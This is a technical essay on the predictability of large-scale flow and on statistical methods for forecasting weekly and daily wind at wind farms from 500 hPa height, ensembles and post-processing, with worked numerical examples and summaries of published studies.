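The amplitude of the wind is proportional to $kA$, so the wind's variance is proportional to $k^2$ times the variance of the height. At 50° north, a wave with wavenumber 4 is about 6,400 km long, and an amplitude of 100 m produces a peak wind of 9 m/s. A wave with wavenumber 16 is 1,600 km long, and the same amplitude would produce 34 m/s. In the real atmosphere, short waves have much smaller amplitudes than long ones, but they still account for a larger share of the variance of wind than of height.

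### Small scales lose predictability first

Small features develop faster than large ones. A cumulus cloud grows in tens of minutes and a large storm over several days, as Toth and Buizza (2019), in *Weather Forecasting: What Sets the Forecast Skill Horizon*, point out. The instabilities that create these features also amplify forecast errors. Toth and Buizza describe the growth of the error variance $v$ with a curve that Edward Lorenz proposed in 1982:

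$$v(t) = \frac{R}{1+e^{-St}} ,$$

where $t$ counts from the moment the error reaches half its final level. The error grows exponentially at rate $S$ while it is small, then levels off at $R$, where the forecast is no better than a randomly chosen weather map. Smaller features have a larger $S$ and reach their ceiling sooner.

Better observations delay this loss, but possibly only up to a point. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features spread to larger ones. Suppose that an error needs about one turnover time, the time in which a feature changes substantially, to spread to features twice as large. If kinetic energy falls with wavenumber as $k^{-5/3}$, halving the size of a feature multiplies its turnover time by $2^{-2/3} = 0.63$. Observing ever smaller features then adds ever shorter extensions to the forecast, and the total cannot exceed

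$$1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + \dots \approx 2.7$$

turnover times of the largest features. If energy falls as $k^{-3}$, the turnover time is the same at every scale and the sum has no limit. The atmosphere is close to the first case at scales below a few hundred kilometres and to the second above them, according to Buizza and Leutbecher. In one configuration Lorenz put the limit at 16.8 days. Buizza and Leutbecher also cite a later simulation in which forecasts for the middle latitudes took about 45 days to become indistinguishable from climatology, so the exact limit remains uncertain.

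It is much clearer that small features lose predictability before large ones. Toth and Buizza reproduce results for Canadian forecasts of the 500 hPa height from January 2002. Features of about 3,000 km were usefully predictable (correlation above 0.6) for six days, and features of about 500 km for one day. They also describe an experiment in which a model simulation stood in for the real atmosphere. Forecasts of the wind about 8 km up had lost all information on features smaller than 300 km after two days, 750 km after four days and 1,500 km after a week. After two weeks, a little information remained on features larger than 5,000 km. Forecasts have improved since 2002, but such improvements delay the loss at each scale without changing the order.

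### A two-wave example

Suppose the height field consists of two independent waves, one at wavenumber 4 with an amplitude of 120 m and one at wavenumber 16 with an amplitude of 40 m. The long wave then has 90% of the height variance and the short wave 10%. Multiplying these shares by $k^2$ gives $16 \times 0.9 = 14.4$ and $256 \times 0.1 = 25.6$, so the long wave has 36% of the wind variance and the short wave 64%.

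About a week ahead, the model could plausibly forecast the long wave with a correlation of 0.8 and the short wave with a correlation of 0. The forecast would still contain short waves of realistic size, but in the wrong places.

The whole forecast's correlation is the average of the two waves' correlations, weighted by their shares of the variance. This is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ for height and $0.36 \times 0.8 = 0.29$ for wind. Height appears to be far more predictable than wind, although the model forecasts each wave equally well in both variables.

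Deleting the short wave from the wind forecast leaves the covariance with the true wind at 0.29, because the forecast short wave had no relation to the outcome. The standard deviation of the forecast falls from 1 to $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$, so the correlation rises to $0.29/0.6 = 0.48$.

A forecaster could instead regress the wind on the long wave of height. The true long wave explains 36% of the variance of the wind, so $\rho = 0.6$. With $r = 0.8$, the product rule gives $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ again. The regression adds no skill to the wind forecast because the long wave in the wind is a rescaled and shifted copy of the long wave in the height.

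| | Height | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the long wave | 90% | 36% |
| Correlation of the raw forecast | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Correlation without the short wave | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Correlation of regression on the long wave of height | – | 0.48 |

With many waves, let $w_i$ be the share of the variance in wave $i$ and $c_i$ the correlation of its forecast. The raw forecast has a correlation of $\sum w_i c_i$. The best filter multiplies each wave by its own $c_i$, which raises the correlation to $\sqrt{\sum w_i c_i^2}$. The gain is largest for a variable, such as wind, that has some of its variance in well-forecast waves and some in badly forecast ones.

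Regression on height raises the correlation from 0.29 to 0.48 only if something suppresses the short wave, such as a predictor limited to a few large patterns, MOS coefficients that give the short wave little or no weight, or an ensemble mean. If the predictors include both waves, perfect prognosis recovers the geostrophic relation exactly and reproduces the raw wind forecast, including its misplaced short waves, so the correlation stays at 0.29. A coarse grid may not be enough, because the 2.7-degree grid that Tian and colleagues use still resolves a wave 1,600 km long.

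The two-wave example treats one component of the wind, but a turbine responds to wind speed. Storms raise a region's average wind speed for the week whatever exact track they take. Toth and Buizza distinguish tracking individual weather features from predicting how often they occur under a given large-scale flow, which remains possible for longer. A long-wave pattern that brings frequent storms may therefore predict weekly wind speed better than the example suggests. The same is true of the direct forecast, because its ensemble members contain those storms.

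### The fair rival

Averaging an ensemble also filters out the misplaced short waves. Suppose the two-wave forecast comes from a reliable ensemble in which each member has the correlations given above. The table compares the ensemble-mean wind before and after deleting the short wave.

| Members | Direct wind forecast | Filtered direct forecast, or regression on the long wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
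| 10 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0.54 | 0.54 |

A regression on the long wave would improve on a single direct forecast by two-thirds. With a 50-member ensemble, the improvement would be about 2%. The filtered direct forecast would match the regression at every ensemble size.

Real forecasts behave similarly. Buizza and Leutbecher recomputed their limits of skill after removing small scales from both the forecasts and the reanalysis. The limits below, in days, are for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

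| Field | Detail down to 170 km | Down to 670 km | Down to 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z500 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| West-east wind, 850 hPa | 17 | 18 | 27.5 |
| West-east wind, 200 hPa | 23.5 | 24 | 32 |
| Temperature, 850 hPa | 23 | 24 | More than 32 |

The strongest filter adds ten and a half days of forecast skill for the wind at 850 hPa but only two for Z500, because Z500 has little small-scale variance to remove. Forecasts of the filtered wind even stay skillful longer than those of the filtered height. In the southern hemisphere, the same filter adds four days for the wind and two for the height. Across the variables studied, each day of time averaging also adds about half a day of skill.

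The limit of 27.5 days applies to a wind field smoothed over thousands of kilometres, but a wind farm is also affected by smaller scales. In the two-wave example, the filtered forecast has a correlation of 0.8 with the filtered truth but only 0.48 with the full wind. The unfiltered wind at 200 hPa, roughly 12 km up, keeps its skill slightly longer than Z500, so the factor $k^2$ cannot fully explain the gap between Z500 and the wind at 850 hPa. Some of the gap may come from their difference in altitude.

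A regression on height should therefore be compared with a direct wind forecast that has had equivalent treatment, including averaging over all members, a filter suited to the lead time, and calibration. Toth and Buizza warn that too weak a filter leaves noise in the forecast and too strong a filter removes signal. Smoothing the wind map can also remove useful detail near the ground, where hills and coasts create small-scale differences that stay in place and recur with every westerly flow. A better comparison is with a regression of the local wind on the smoothed wind forecast, trained on the same data as the height regression, because any remaining advantage then comes from height rather than from smoothing.

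A gain from filtering noise shrinks as the ensemble grows, unlike a gain from correcting a fault in the model. For a single decision, the source of the gain doesn't matter to a wind farm operator, who just needs a good forecast. Z500 is also a convenient filter because the height field is already mostly smooth.

### Where a real gain can arise

Filtering cannot help if the model forecasts the flow correctly but converts it into the wrong wind near the ground. Tian and colleagues give several reasons why forecasts are weaker at the surface than aloft. Global models do not resolve many small-scale processes near the surface, and the formulas used to approximate them are uncertain. Satellites and weather balloons also measure the starting state well at altitude, while surface observations vary in quality and leave large gaps.

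A height regression is useful for such faults when the error they cause changes with the flow. If the model's ground is too rough everywhere, its wind is too weak by a similar factor in all weather, and rescaling the direct forecast corrects this. But if a site has forest to the west and open sea to the east, and the model blurs them together, its wind is too strong in westerlies and too weak in easterlies. Errors in the boundary layer, the lowest kilometre or so of air that the surface stirs directly, can also change with the flow. A model that mixes this layer too strongly on clear nights will forecast the wrong wind at hub height under high pressure but may still be accurate in a storm.

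Suppose the wind at a site responds to one flow pattern, but the smoothed hills in the model make the model's wind respond to two unrelated patterns, the correct one with a weight of 0.8 and another with a weight of 0.6. If the model forecasts both patterns equally well, the direct forecast from a very large ensemble reaches only 80% of the correlation of a regression on the correct pattern. Adding members or rescaling the forecast cannot recover the rest. Seasonal models can have the same fault on a larger scale when they misrepresent the link between a circulation pattern and the surface weather. If the model instead starts with the wrong soil moisture or snow cover, a regression on height avoids the effects of those errors but cannot supply the right values.

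An experiment in China suggests that better conversion improves forecasts, though it also shows how hard the two kinds of gain are to separate. In *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on four years of reanalysis data to turn global fields with a 25 km grid into fields with a 3 km grid. Most versions also used a detailed terrain map. Applied to global forecasts, the method generally had a lower mean absolute error than the direct forecasts of a physical regional model with the same 3 km grid. However, that score favours smooth forecasts, because it penalizes a misplaced sharp feature twice, once where the model put it and once where it occurred. Sun and colleagues found that plain regression severely over-smoothed radar images, and added a second network to restore realistic detail. The inputs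 also included the coarse wind forecast itself, so the result supports learned conversion in general more than it supports height as a predictor.

### Measured limits for height and wind

Published limits of skill depend on how the limit is defined as well as on the atmosphere. Buizza and Leutbecher require the CRPS to be better than that of climatology at the 99% significance level, using 107 start dates. When they used only 28 dates spread over the year, the limit for Z500 in the northern hemisphere dropped from 21 or 22 days to 18.5, because the test had less power to detect a small advantage. Rauba and colleagues define the limit as the lead time at which average skill reaches zero, which tends to give a longer limit.

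| Study | Variable | Criterion | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buizza and Leutbecher | Z500, instantaneous | Significantly better CRPS | 21–22 days |
| Buizza and Leutbecher | Wind at 850 hPa, instantaneous | Significantly better CRPS | 17 days |
| Lynch and colleagues | Wind at 10 m, weekly, winter | Significant correlation | Days 14–20, not from day 22 |
| *How Skillful Are the European Subseasonal Predictions of Wind Speed* | U100, weekly, European average | Significantly better CRPS | 3 weeks |
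| Rauba and colleagues | Wind at 10 m, weekly | Skill above zero | 50–60 days |
| Rauba and colleagues | Z500 | Skill above zero | Beyond the plotted range |

The three-week figure for U100 comes from the summary by Charantonis and colleagues, who report six weeks for surface temperature. Tian and colleagues cite the same study for a limit of less than about ten days. The three-week figure is the better guide to weekly averages, and it agrees with the results of Lynch and colleagues.

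Averaging over a week makes a great difference to wind forecasts. Lynch and colleagues cite earlier work in which hourly wind forecasts lost almost all skill after five or six days. Their own weekly forecasts used wind at 10 m because ECMWF had archived it for longer, but the correlation at 100 m differed by only about 0.02 two weeks ahead. Skill also varies by season and region. Lynch and colleagues found very limited skill over Europe in summer and autumn, and *Verification of the European subseasonal forecasts of wind speed and temperature* (Goutham, Plougonven and colleagues, 2021) reports more skill for wind in northern than in southern Europe.

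A hemispheric limit for Z500 can also overstate how long the patterns that matter to a particular wind farm stay predictable. The North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in pressure between Iceland and the Azores, strongly influences winter wind in northern Europe. Buizza and Leutbecher cite an assessment in which ECMWF's 2013 forecasts had skill for it up to about day 13, four days further ahead than forecasts from a decade earlier. That assessment used a different measure from theirs, so its result is not directly comparable with 22 days.

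*AIFS-SUBS* (2026) presents a machine-learned weather model for forecasts two to six weeks ahead. The model advances 24 hours at a time instead of six, which cuts a 42-day forecast from 168 steps to 42 and gives errors fewer chances to accumulate. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which a machine-learned model designed for shorter lead times kept substantial skill up to week four and predicted anomalies better than ECMWF's physical model.

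*Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) reports that, over two and a half years of hindcasts, a recent physical model tended to have slightly higher correlations than the machine-learned models for a set of weekly fields that included wind at 10 m. Most of its advantage came from its ensemble mean, as expected if noise filtering accounts for much of the measured skill. In week three, the physical model was also better over the oceans, and it was the only model with an ocean component.

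Rauba and colleagues find that physical ensembles are routinely much worse than climatology at long lead times, while their own model converges towards it. A regression that beats an uncalibrated physical ensemble at those lead times may therefore be doing little more than returning the forecast to climatology. Machine-learned models are also harder to improve on with regression on height. They learn near-surface wind from reanalysis data, much as the regression does, so they should leave fewer conversion errors for it to correct.

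## Reconstruction tests: how much of the wind the observed height explains

One measures $\rho$, the strength of the link between Z500 and U100, by fitting a regression to some years of a reanalysis, applying it to the true Z500 maps from other years, and comparing its estimates with the reanalysis wind. The skill of this reconstruction is an upper limit on the skill of forecasts that use the same predictor and regression. In winter, observed height explains roughly half the variance of weekly wind over Europe. The link is weaker in summer and near mountains.

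### From a height map to a few predictors

A Z500 map has hundreds or thousands of grid points, but neighbouring heights are nearly equal, so the map contains far fewer independent pieces of information. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses it into a few numbers:

1. Subtract the normal height for the date from every map, which leaves anomalies.
2. Define a pattern by giving each grid point a weight, with squared weights that add up to 1. Multiplying a week's anomalies by the weights and adding the results gives one number for that week, its score. PCA selects the pattern whose scores have the largest variance.
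3. Among the patterns at right angles to the first (the products of their weights add up to 0), select the one whose scores have the largest variance, and continue in the same way.
4. Keep the leading patterns and regress the wind on their scores.

The scores of different patterns are uncorrelated, so the shares of wind variance they explain add up. PCA does not use the wind data, so a pattern centred on Greenland can account for much of the variance in height and have almost no effect on the wind in Spain.

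Redundancy analysis (RDA) ranks patterns by how much of the predictand they explain. It usually starts from the leading PCA scores, each scaled to a variance of 1. Let $c_{gj}$ be the covariance between the wind at grid point $g$ and score $j$. A combination of the scores with weights $v_j$, whose squares add up to 1, explains a total wind variance of

$$\sum_g \Big(\sum_j c_{gj}\,v_j\Big)^2 .$$

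RDA selects the weights that maximize this sum. It then finds the best combination uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The singular value decomposition of the covariances $c_{gj}$ gives all the combinations at once.

Suppose pattern A accounts for 80% of the height variance and correlates at 0.2 with the wind at a site, while pattern B accounts for 20% and correlates at 0.6. PCA ranks A first, and A alone explains $0.2^2 = 4\%$ of the wind variance. RDA combines A and B, weighted in the ratio 0.2 to 0.6, into a single pattern that explains $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 40\%$.

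A regression on both principal components would also explain 40%. Tippett, DelSole and colleagues (2008) show in *Regression-based methods for finding coupled patterns* that, in general, PCA and RDA lead to the same regression if the forecaster keeps all the patterns, and differ only when the forecaster keeps a few.

*Statistical Downscaling to Improve the Subseasonal Predictions of Energy-Relevant Surface Variables* finds that RDA patterns explain more of the variance in U100 and temperature across Europe than principal components do. Summarizing this work, Charantonis and colleagues call the difference significant and say the team kept the number of patterns that maximized the average share of variance explained.

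The advantage of RDA depends on the data. When Tippett and colleagues estimated rainfall in north-eastern Brazil from a climate model's rainfall, six pattern methods, including both of these, gave fairly similar results. Most of the differences were statistically insignificant, possibly because the data contained only one or two meaningful patterns, which every method found. RDA also uses the predictand to choose its patterns, so chance relationships in a short record can influence the choice.

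### Weekly winter wind over Europe

Tian and colleagues reconstructed weekly U100 in winter from Z500 over the Atlantic and Europe. They compared linear regression with a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the map and combines the results through nonlinear functions. Their benchmark was the average wind on the same dates in the previous 15 years. The table shows errors for winters left out of the fit.

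| Method | Mean squared error, (m/s)² | Typical error, m/s | Reduction in average error | Average of local reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 4.21 | 2.05 | – | – |
| Linear regression | 2.39 | 1.55 | 43% | 40% |
| Neural network | 2.04 | 1.43 | 52% | 47% |

The fourth column gives the share of variance that the height explains over the region as a whole, calculated from the second column as $1 - 2.39/4.21 = 0.43$ and $1 - 2.04/4.21 = 0.52$. Tian and colleagues report the figures in the last column, which are averages of the reductions at each grid point.

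The two calculations differ because errors are larger at sea. If regression cuts the error from 8 to 4 at a sea point and from 2 to 1.4 at a land point, the reductions are 50% and 30%, which average 40%. Adding the errors first gives a fall from 10 to 5.4, or 46%, because the sea point accounts for most of the total. The gap in the published figures therefore suggests that regression works relatively better where the wind varies more. For a wind farm on land, the lower figures are the better guide.

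Taking square roots of 43% and 52% gives a $\rho$ of about 0.66 for linear regression and 0.72 for the network. These values may be slightly too high, because a 15-year average is an imperfect climatology. If the years are independent, the squared error of this average exceeds the true variance by one fifteenth. Correcting for this lowers the explained shares to about 39% and 48%, and $\rho$ to 0.63 and 0.70.

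Both regressions beat climatology significantly at every grid point, and by about 50% in western Europe, but their typical error is still about 1.5 m/s even with a perfect height map. Better height forecasts therefore won't let these regressions predict weekly wind from Z500 to within 1 m/s for an operator who needs that accuracy.

### Why a nonlinear regression does better, and why forecasts may not benefit

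One source of nonlinearity is that wind speed is never negative. Suppose the west-east wind at a site averages 3 m/s. A flow anomaly of +6 m/s then gives a speed of 9 m/s, but an anomaly of −6 m/s gives a wind of −3 m/s, which is a speed of 3 m/s from the east. If the average were zero, both anomalies would give a speed of 6 m/s, and a linear regression of speed on the anomaly would show no relationship.

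Averaged over grid points, the network's error was 11% lower than linear regression's. The improvement was largest over areas with highly variable wind, such as the North Sea and the Bay of Biscay. The network did worse than linear regression over the Pyrenees, the Alps and the Scandinavian mountains.

Much of the gain is likely to disappear when forecast heights replace true ones. Let the true flow and its forecast be normally distributed with a correlation of $r$. The square of the forecast then has a correlation of only $r^2$ with the square of the true flow. Suppose that a linear term explains 43.2% of the wind variance and a squared term accounts for the network's additional 8.3%. Under the product rule, the best forecast from the predicted flow explains

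$$0.432\,r^2 + 0.083\,r^4$$

of the wind variance. With a perfect forecast, the squared term adds 19% to what the linear term explains. With $r = 0.5$ it adds only 5%, and the total rises from 10.8% to 11.3%. The network's real nonlinearity is more complicated than a square, but this calculation is consistent with the forecast experiments by Tian and colleagues, in which its advantage in squared error disappeared after the second week.

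### More coefficients than weeks

The linear regression uses 1,298 predictors for each wind point and has about 345,000 coefficients in total. For each test, Tian and colleagues trained it on 18 winters of about 13 weeks each, or about 234 separate weeks. Overlapping weeks would increase the count but add little new information.

With more predictors than weeks, ordinary least squares can match every week in the training data exactly, including its random variations, but the regression then predicts new winters badly. This problem, called overfitting, can be serious even with far fewer predictors. Suppose five patterns contain all the information the height provides about the wind and can explain 50% of the wind variance, and the forecaster adds more patterns that have no real effect. With 234 independent weeks, least squares would on average give the following results.

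| Patterns in the regression | Variance explained in the training data | Variance explained in new data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 49% |
| 20 | 54% | 45% |
| 100 | 71% | 12% |

Tian and colleagues limited overfitting with weight decay, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. The fit then minimizes

$$\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \beta_i^2 .$$

A large $\lambda$ makes the regression spread its weight over many neighbouring heights, so it cannot fit random variations by using sharp differences between adjacent points. Its effective number of free coefficients is therefore much smaller than 1,298.

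They also chose such settings without using the test winters. They divided 27 winters into three blocks of nine. For each test, they chose the settings by splitting the other 18 winters into six groups and leaving out one group at a time, then applied the regression to the remaining nine winters. The 43% result should therefore be free of the inflation in the middle column of the table above.

Overfitting could still have lowered the linear result. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere on the map, which restricts it in a different way from weight decay, so some of its 11% advantage might come from better control of overfitting rather than from nonlinearity. A linear regression on 10 or 20 principal components, trained on the same winters, would help to separate these two effects. Tian and colleagues found that adding layers to the network did not reduce its error,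 and concluded that the available data could not support a more complex network.

### Daily wind over France

The index that Alonzo and colleagues used for daily near-surface wind in and around France is a more compact nonlinear regression. In terms of the scores $X_1,\dots,X_N$ of the leading Z500 patterns, it is

$$I = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i X_i + \sum_i \beta_{ii} X_i^2 + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} X_i X_j .$$

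The squares and products let the index represent effects such as the reversal of wind direction. They also make the number of coefficients grow quickly, from 21 with five patterns to 496 with 30.

The index is a best estimate of the wind speed. To obtain a full distribution, Alonzo and colleagues looked at what the wind had done on past days with a similar index. If $Y_t$ and $I_t$ are the wind and the index on day $t$, the estimated density is

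$$\hat p(y \mid I=i) = \frac{\sum_t K_{h_1}(y-Y_t)\,K_{h_2}(i-I_t)}{\sum_t K_{h_2}(i-I_t)} ,$$

where $K_h$ is a bell-shaped curve of width $h$. The formula works like a smoothed histogram in which days count more if their index was close to today's. The spread and shape of the distribution can therefore change with the flow, whereas ordinary regression assumes the same scatter in all weather.

The reconstruction tests fitted the method to data from 1979 to 1998, applied it to observed heights from 1999 onwards, and compared its 90% intervals with those of the seasonal climatology. The last column below converts the interval widths into a rough share of explained variance, assuming that width is proportional to standard deviation.

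| Season | Climatology, m/s | Given the height, m/s | Implied share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.9 | 5.2 | 43% |
| Winter | 7.9 | 5.5 | 52% |
| Spring | 6.4 | 5.1 | 36% |
| Summer | 5.8 | 4.8 | 32% |
| Autumn | 7.7 | 5.4 | 51% |

Height narrows the interval by about 30% in winter and 17% in summer. The implied shares of the wind that height explains in winter are close to those of Tian and colleagues, although the two studies differ in region, height above ground and averaging period. Weekly averaging strengthens the link between height and wind by removing brief local variations that Z500 cannot explain, but weakens it by blurring passing storms in the height map, because those storms still raise the week's average wind speed.

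To check whether the wind falls inside these intervals as often as it should, Alonzo and colleagues calculated the probability that each day's distribution gave to a wind no stronger than the one observed. If the distributions are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The team tested for this using every third day, because winds on consecutive days are related. The height-based distributions passed in the north of the region but failed in large parts of the mountainous south, where the narrow intervals are not evidence that the height is informative and the implied shares overstate how much of the wind it explains.

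The way the number of patterns was chosen may also make the results look too good. At each location, Alonzo and colleagues tried six versions with between five and 30 patterns. They kept the one with the narrowest intervals among those that passed the calibration test, or the one closest to passing if all failed. They used the same validation years to make this choice and to report the results. Tippett and colleagues warn that such a choice makes skill look too high, and recommend a third set of data for the final test.

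### Where the link is weak

Z500 alone cannot determine the wind near the ground, because that wind also depends on the temperature of the air below the 500 hPa level. Warm air expands, so the layer between 1,000 and 500 hPa thickens by about 20 m for each degree of warming. If the layer is 5 degrees warmer at one place than at another 1,000 km away, it is 100 m thicker there. At 50° north, this changes the geostrophic wind by about 9 m/s between the bottom and the top of the layer. Two weeks with identical Z500 maps can therefore have quite different winds at hub height.

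Mountains further weaken the link between height and wind. In southern France, valleys channel the air into two strong local winds, the Mistral between the Alps and the Massif Central and the Tramontane between the Pyrenees and the Massif Central. Alonzo and colleagues found that the height-based intervals were wide where these winds blow and miscalibrated in much of the area. South of the Massif Central, the best version used only five patterns. In northern France, by contrast, the climatological interval was more than 1.4 times as wide as the height-based one, and in the north-east it was 1.8 times as wide in winter and autumn.

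Both studies also describe wind averaged over areas much larger than a wind farm. Tian and colleagues' grid boxes are about 300 km across. If the wind at a turbine correlates at 0.9 with the wind in its grid box, the product rule lowers $\rho$ from 0.66 to 0.59, and the explained share from 43% to 35%. An operator with several years of site measurements can use them as the predictand instead of assuming this correlation.

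### What extra predictors add

Adding predictors is an obvious way to explain more of the wind. In *A comparative study of convolutional neural network models for wind field downscaling*, Höhlein, Kern and colleagues (2020) trained regressions to turn short-range forecasts of wind 100 m above the ground on a 31 km grid into forecasts on a 9 km grid over central and southern Europe. All versions used the coarse wind, and some also used Z500, boundary-layer depth, surface roughness, or detailed maps of terrain and coasts.

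To see which predictors mattered, they shuffled one at a time, breaking its relationship to the wind, and measured how much the error increased. Shuffling the coarse wind increased it by far the most. To their surprise, shuffling surface roughness had almost no effect and shuffling boundary-layer depth had little. Z500 mattered mainly in the simpler networks. Detailed terrain maps reduced the errors of the nonlinear networks, whereas adding weather variables made the separate linear regressions for each grid point overfit more.

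Boundary-layer depth could still be useful alongside Z500 alone. The extra variables added little here because the coarse wind already reflects the model's boundary layer and surface. Several weeks ahead, however, the coarse wind is itself the hard variable to forecast. Including it would raise the upper limit on skill in a reconstruction test without necessarily improving the forecast.

The same applies to adding finer patterns of Z500. If pattern $i$ explains a share $s_i$ of the wind variance and its forecast has a correlation of $r_i$ with the truth, the forecast patterns together explain about $\sum s_i r_i^2$ of the variance. Suppose broad patterns explain 30% with $r = 0.5$, and fine patterns explain another 13% with $r = 0.1$. Adding the fine patterns raises the variance explained from 30% to 43% in the reconstruction, but only from 7.5% to 7.6% in the forecast. With limited training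 data, the error from estimating their coefficients could easily exceed that gain.

### Requirements for a useful predictor

The European project VALUE compared downscaling methods under the same ideal conditions as these reconstructions, using predictors from a reanalysis to estimate daily temperature and precipitation at 86 stations between 1979 and 2008. *Statistical downscaling skill under present climate conditions* (Maraun, Widmann and Gutiérrez, 2018) summarizes the results. The project did not test wind, but its conclusions about predictors apply to any perfect-prognosis regression.

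The predictors have to explain a large part of the local variability on the time scales of interest. In VALUE, simple linear regression did fairly well for temperature. For daily precipitation it got little right apart from the average, mainly because the predictors explained only a small share of the variability and precipitation has a very skewed distribution. Maraun and colleagues conclude that performance depends strongly on both the predictors and the form of the regression. They did not compare predictors systematically, so their results do not rank them.

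The weather model also has to simulate the predictors well, and a reconstruction test cannot check this. Some VALUE regressions scored well when they estimated the temperature at a station from the reanalysis surface temperature nearby. Maraun and colleagues expect these regressions to perform much worse with predictors from a climate model, which simulates surface temperature less well. An operator who used wind 10 m above the ground as a predictor would have a similar problem. It would reconstruct U100 much better than Z500 does, but a model that forecasts either wind badly will usually forecast the other badly too. Large-scale predictors are safer because, as *Perfect Prognosis* (2017) explains, climate models often simulate passing highs and lows reasonably well even when they cannot simulate regional processes.

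Finally, the relationship has to remain stable between the training years and the forecast years. There is some evidence of this stability in northern France, where the climatology from 1979 to 1998 failed the calibration test in the later years but the height-based distributions passed. Alonzo and colleagues attribute the failure to trends in the wind over one or two decades. The height-based method's success suggests that changes in the large-scale flow caused much of the shift in the wind, and that the link between flow and wind remained stable.

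Global warming is a more predictable threat to the regression's stability. It expands the air below 500 hPa, which raises Z500 almost everywhere. A uniform rise doesn't change the slope of the height field, so it should have no direct effect on the wind, but a regression on the heights themselves could still turn it into a false trend in wind speed. Tian and colleagues guard against this by removing the linear trend in the area-average height before fitting the regression.

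## Station studies: correcting forecasts days ahead with other variables

A day ahead, the direct wind forecast is much harder to beat than it is three weeks ahead. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, corrected gust forecasts up to 21 hours ahead for 175 German weather stations. After a simple correction, the direct forecast had a typical error of 1.80 m/s, compared with 3.26 m/s for climatology, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83. Even with a perfect Z500 map, Tian and colleagues' regressions reached correlations of only about 0.66 to 0.72 for weekly wind. These correlations are for different kinds of wind, but the gap is large enough to explain why forecasters at these lead times usually use other variables to correct the direct forecast rather than replace it.

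### From height maps to archived forecasts

The weather models of the 1950s forecast the large-scale flow but not the weather at the ground, so there was no direct model forecast to use instead of a regression on the height of a pressure surface. In 1959 Klein and colleagues estimated five-day average surface temperatures from the height of the 700 hPa surface, about 3 km up. They fitted their equations to observed heights, a method called perfect prognosis. By 1972 Glahn and Lowry had archived model forecasts, which they used to fit MOS equations for wind near the ground, maximum temperature and the chance of precipitation.

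With accurate coefficients, MOS has a smaller error than the RAN method of Marzban and colleagues, but RAN also uses a long reanalysis, so a short forecast archive harms it less. Suppose the two-day height forecast correlates at 0.90 with the true height and 0.65 with the wind, and the true height correlates at 0.66 with the wind. With perfectly known coefficients, MOS would explain 42.3% of the wind variance and RAN 41.9%. If RAN uses 5,000 independent days of reanalysis, errors in the MOS coefficients outweigh this advantage when the archive holds fewer than about 300 independent forecasts. If every third day counts as independent, one season supplies about 30 such forecasts a year, so MOS would need about ten years of forecasts from an unchanged model to match RAN.

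The predictor also need not be valid at the same time as the predictand. In an example from Marzban and colleagues, a forecaster could estimate Wednesday's temperature near the ground from the 700 hPa height forecast for Tuesday, which is more accurate than the one for Wednesday because its lead time is a day shorter. This helps if the model loses skill between Tuesday and Wednesday faster than the actual relationship between height and temperature weakens with the delay. Marzban and colleagues therefore suggest treating the predictor's valid time as another quantity to optimize.

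Forecasters can also combine the two methods. Vislocky and Young (1989), in *The use of perfect prog forecasts to improve model output statistics forecasts*, reasoned that perfect prognosis, with its longer records, might capture local climate, seasonal effects and types of weather pattern that a short MOS archive misses. They made perfect-prognosis forecasts of the chance of precipitation by looking up similar past weather maps, by logistic regression (a regression for probabilities), and by a mixture of both. They then combined each with the MOS forecast and tested the results over six months at four stations in Pennsylvania. All three combinations were slightly better than MOS alone, but the probability that chance produced the improvement ranged from 6% to 33%, so the evidence for the idea is weak.

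### A full distribution from the ensemble

MOS in its simplest form attaches nearly the same uncertainty to every forecast. In ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), the uncertainty grows and shrinks with the spread of the ensemble. Forecasters use EMOS for circulation indices and, with a normal distribution, for temperature. Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2010), in *Probabilistic forecasts of wind speed*, adapted it to wind speed, which cannot be negative, and tested it on forecasts of maximum wind speed 48 hours ahead in the Pacific Northwest of North America. The corrected forecasts were calibrated and substantially better than the raw ensemble and climatology.

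Baran and Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts*, use a normal distribution cut off at zero. For a single ensemble with mean $\bar f$ and variance $S^2$, its location $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$ are

$$\mu = a + b^2 \bar f, \qquad \sigma^2 = c^2 + d^2 S^2 .$$

The squares on the coefficients prevent a stronger wind forecast from lowering the location, or a wider ensemble from narrowing the distribution. The probability of a wind no stronger than $y$ is

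$$P(Y \le y) = \frac{\Phi\!\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)} ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Dividing by $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ restores a total probability of 1 after the cut at zero.

Suppose the ensemble for tomorrow has a mean of 2.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and fitting to past data gave $a=0$, $b^2=0.8$, $c^2=2$ and $d^2=2$. Then $\mu = 2$ m/s and $\sigma^2 = 2 + 2 = 4$, so $\sigma = 2$ m/s. The table compares this forecast with the raw ensemble, treated as a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation.

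| | Raw ensemble | EMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, m/s | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Chance of wind above 5 m/s | 0.6% | 7.9% |
| CRPS if the wind turns out to be 2.5 m/s | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| CRPS if the wind turns out to be 5 m/s | 1.94 | 1.67 |

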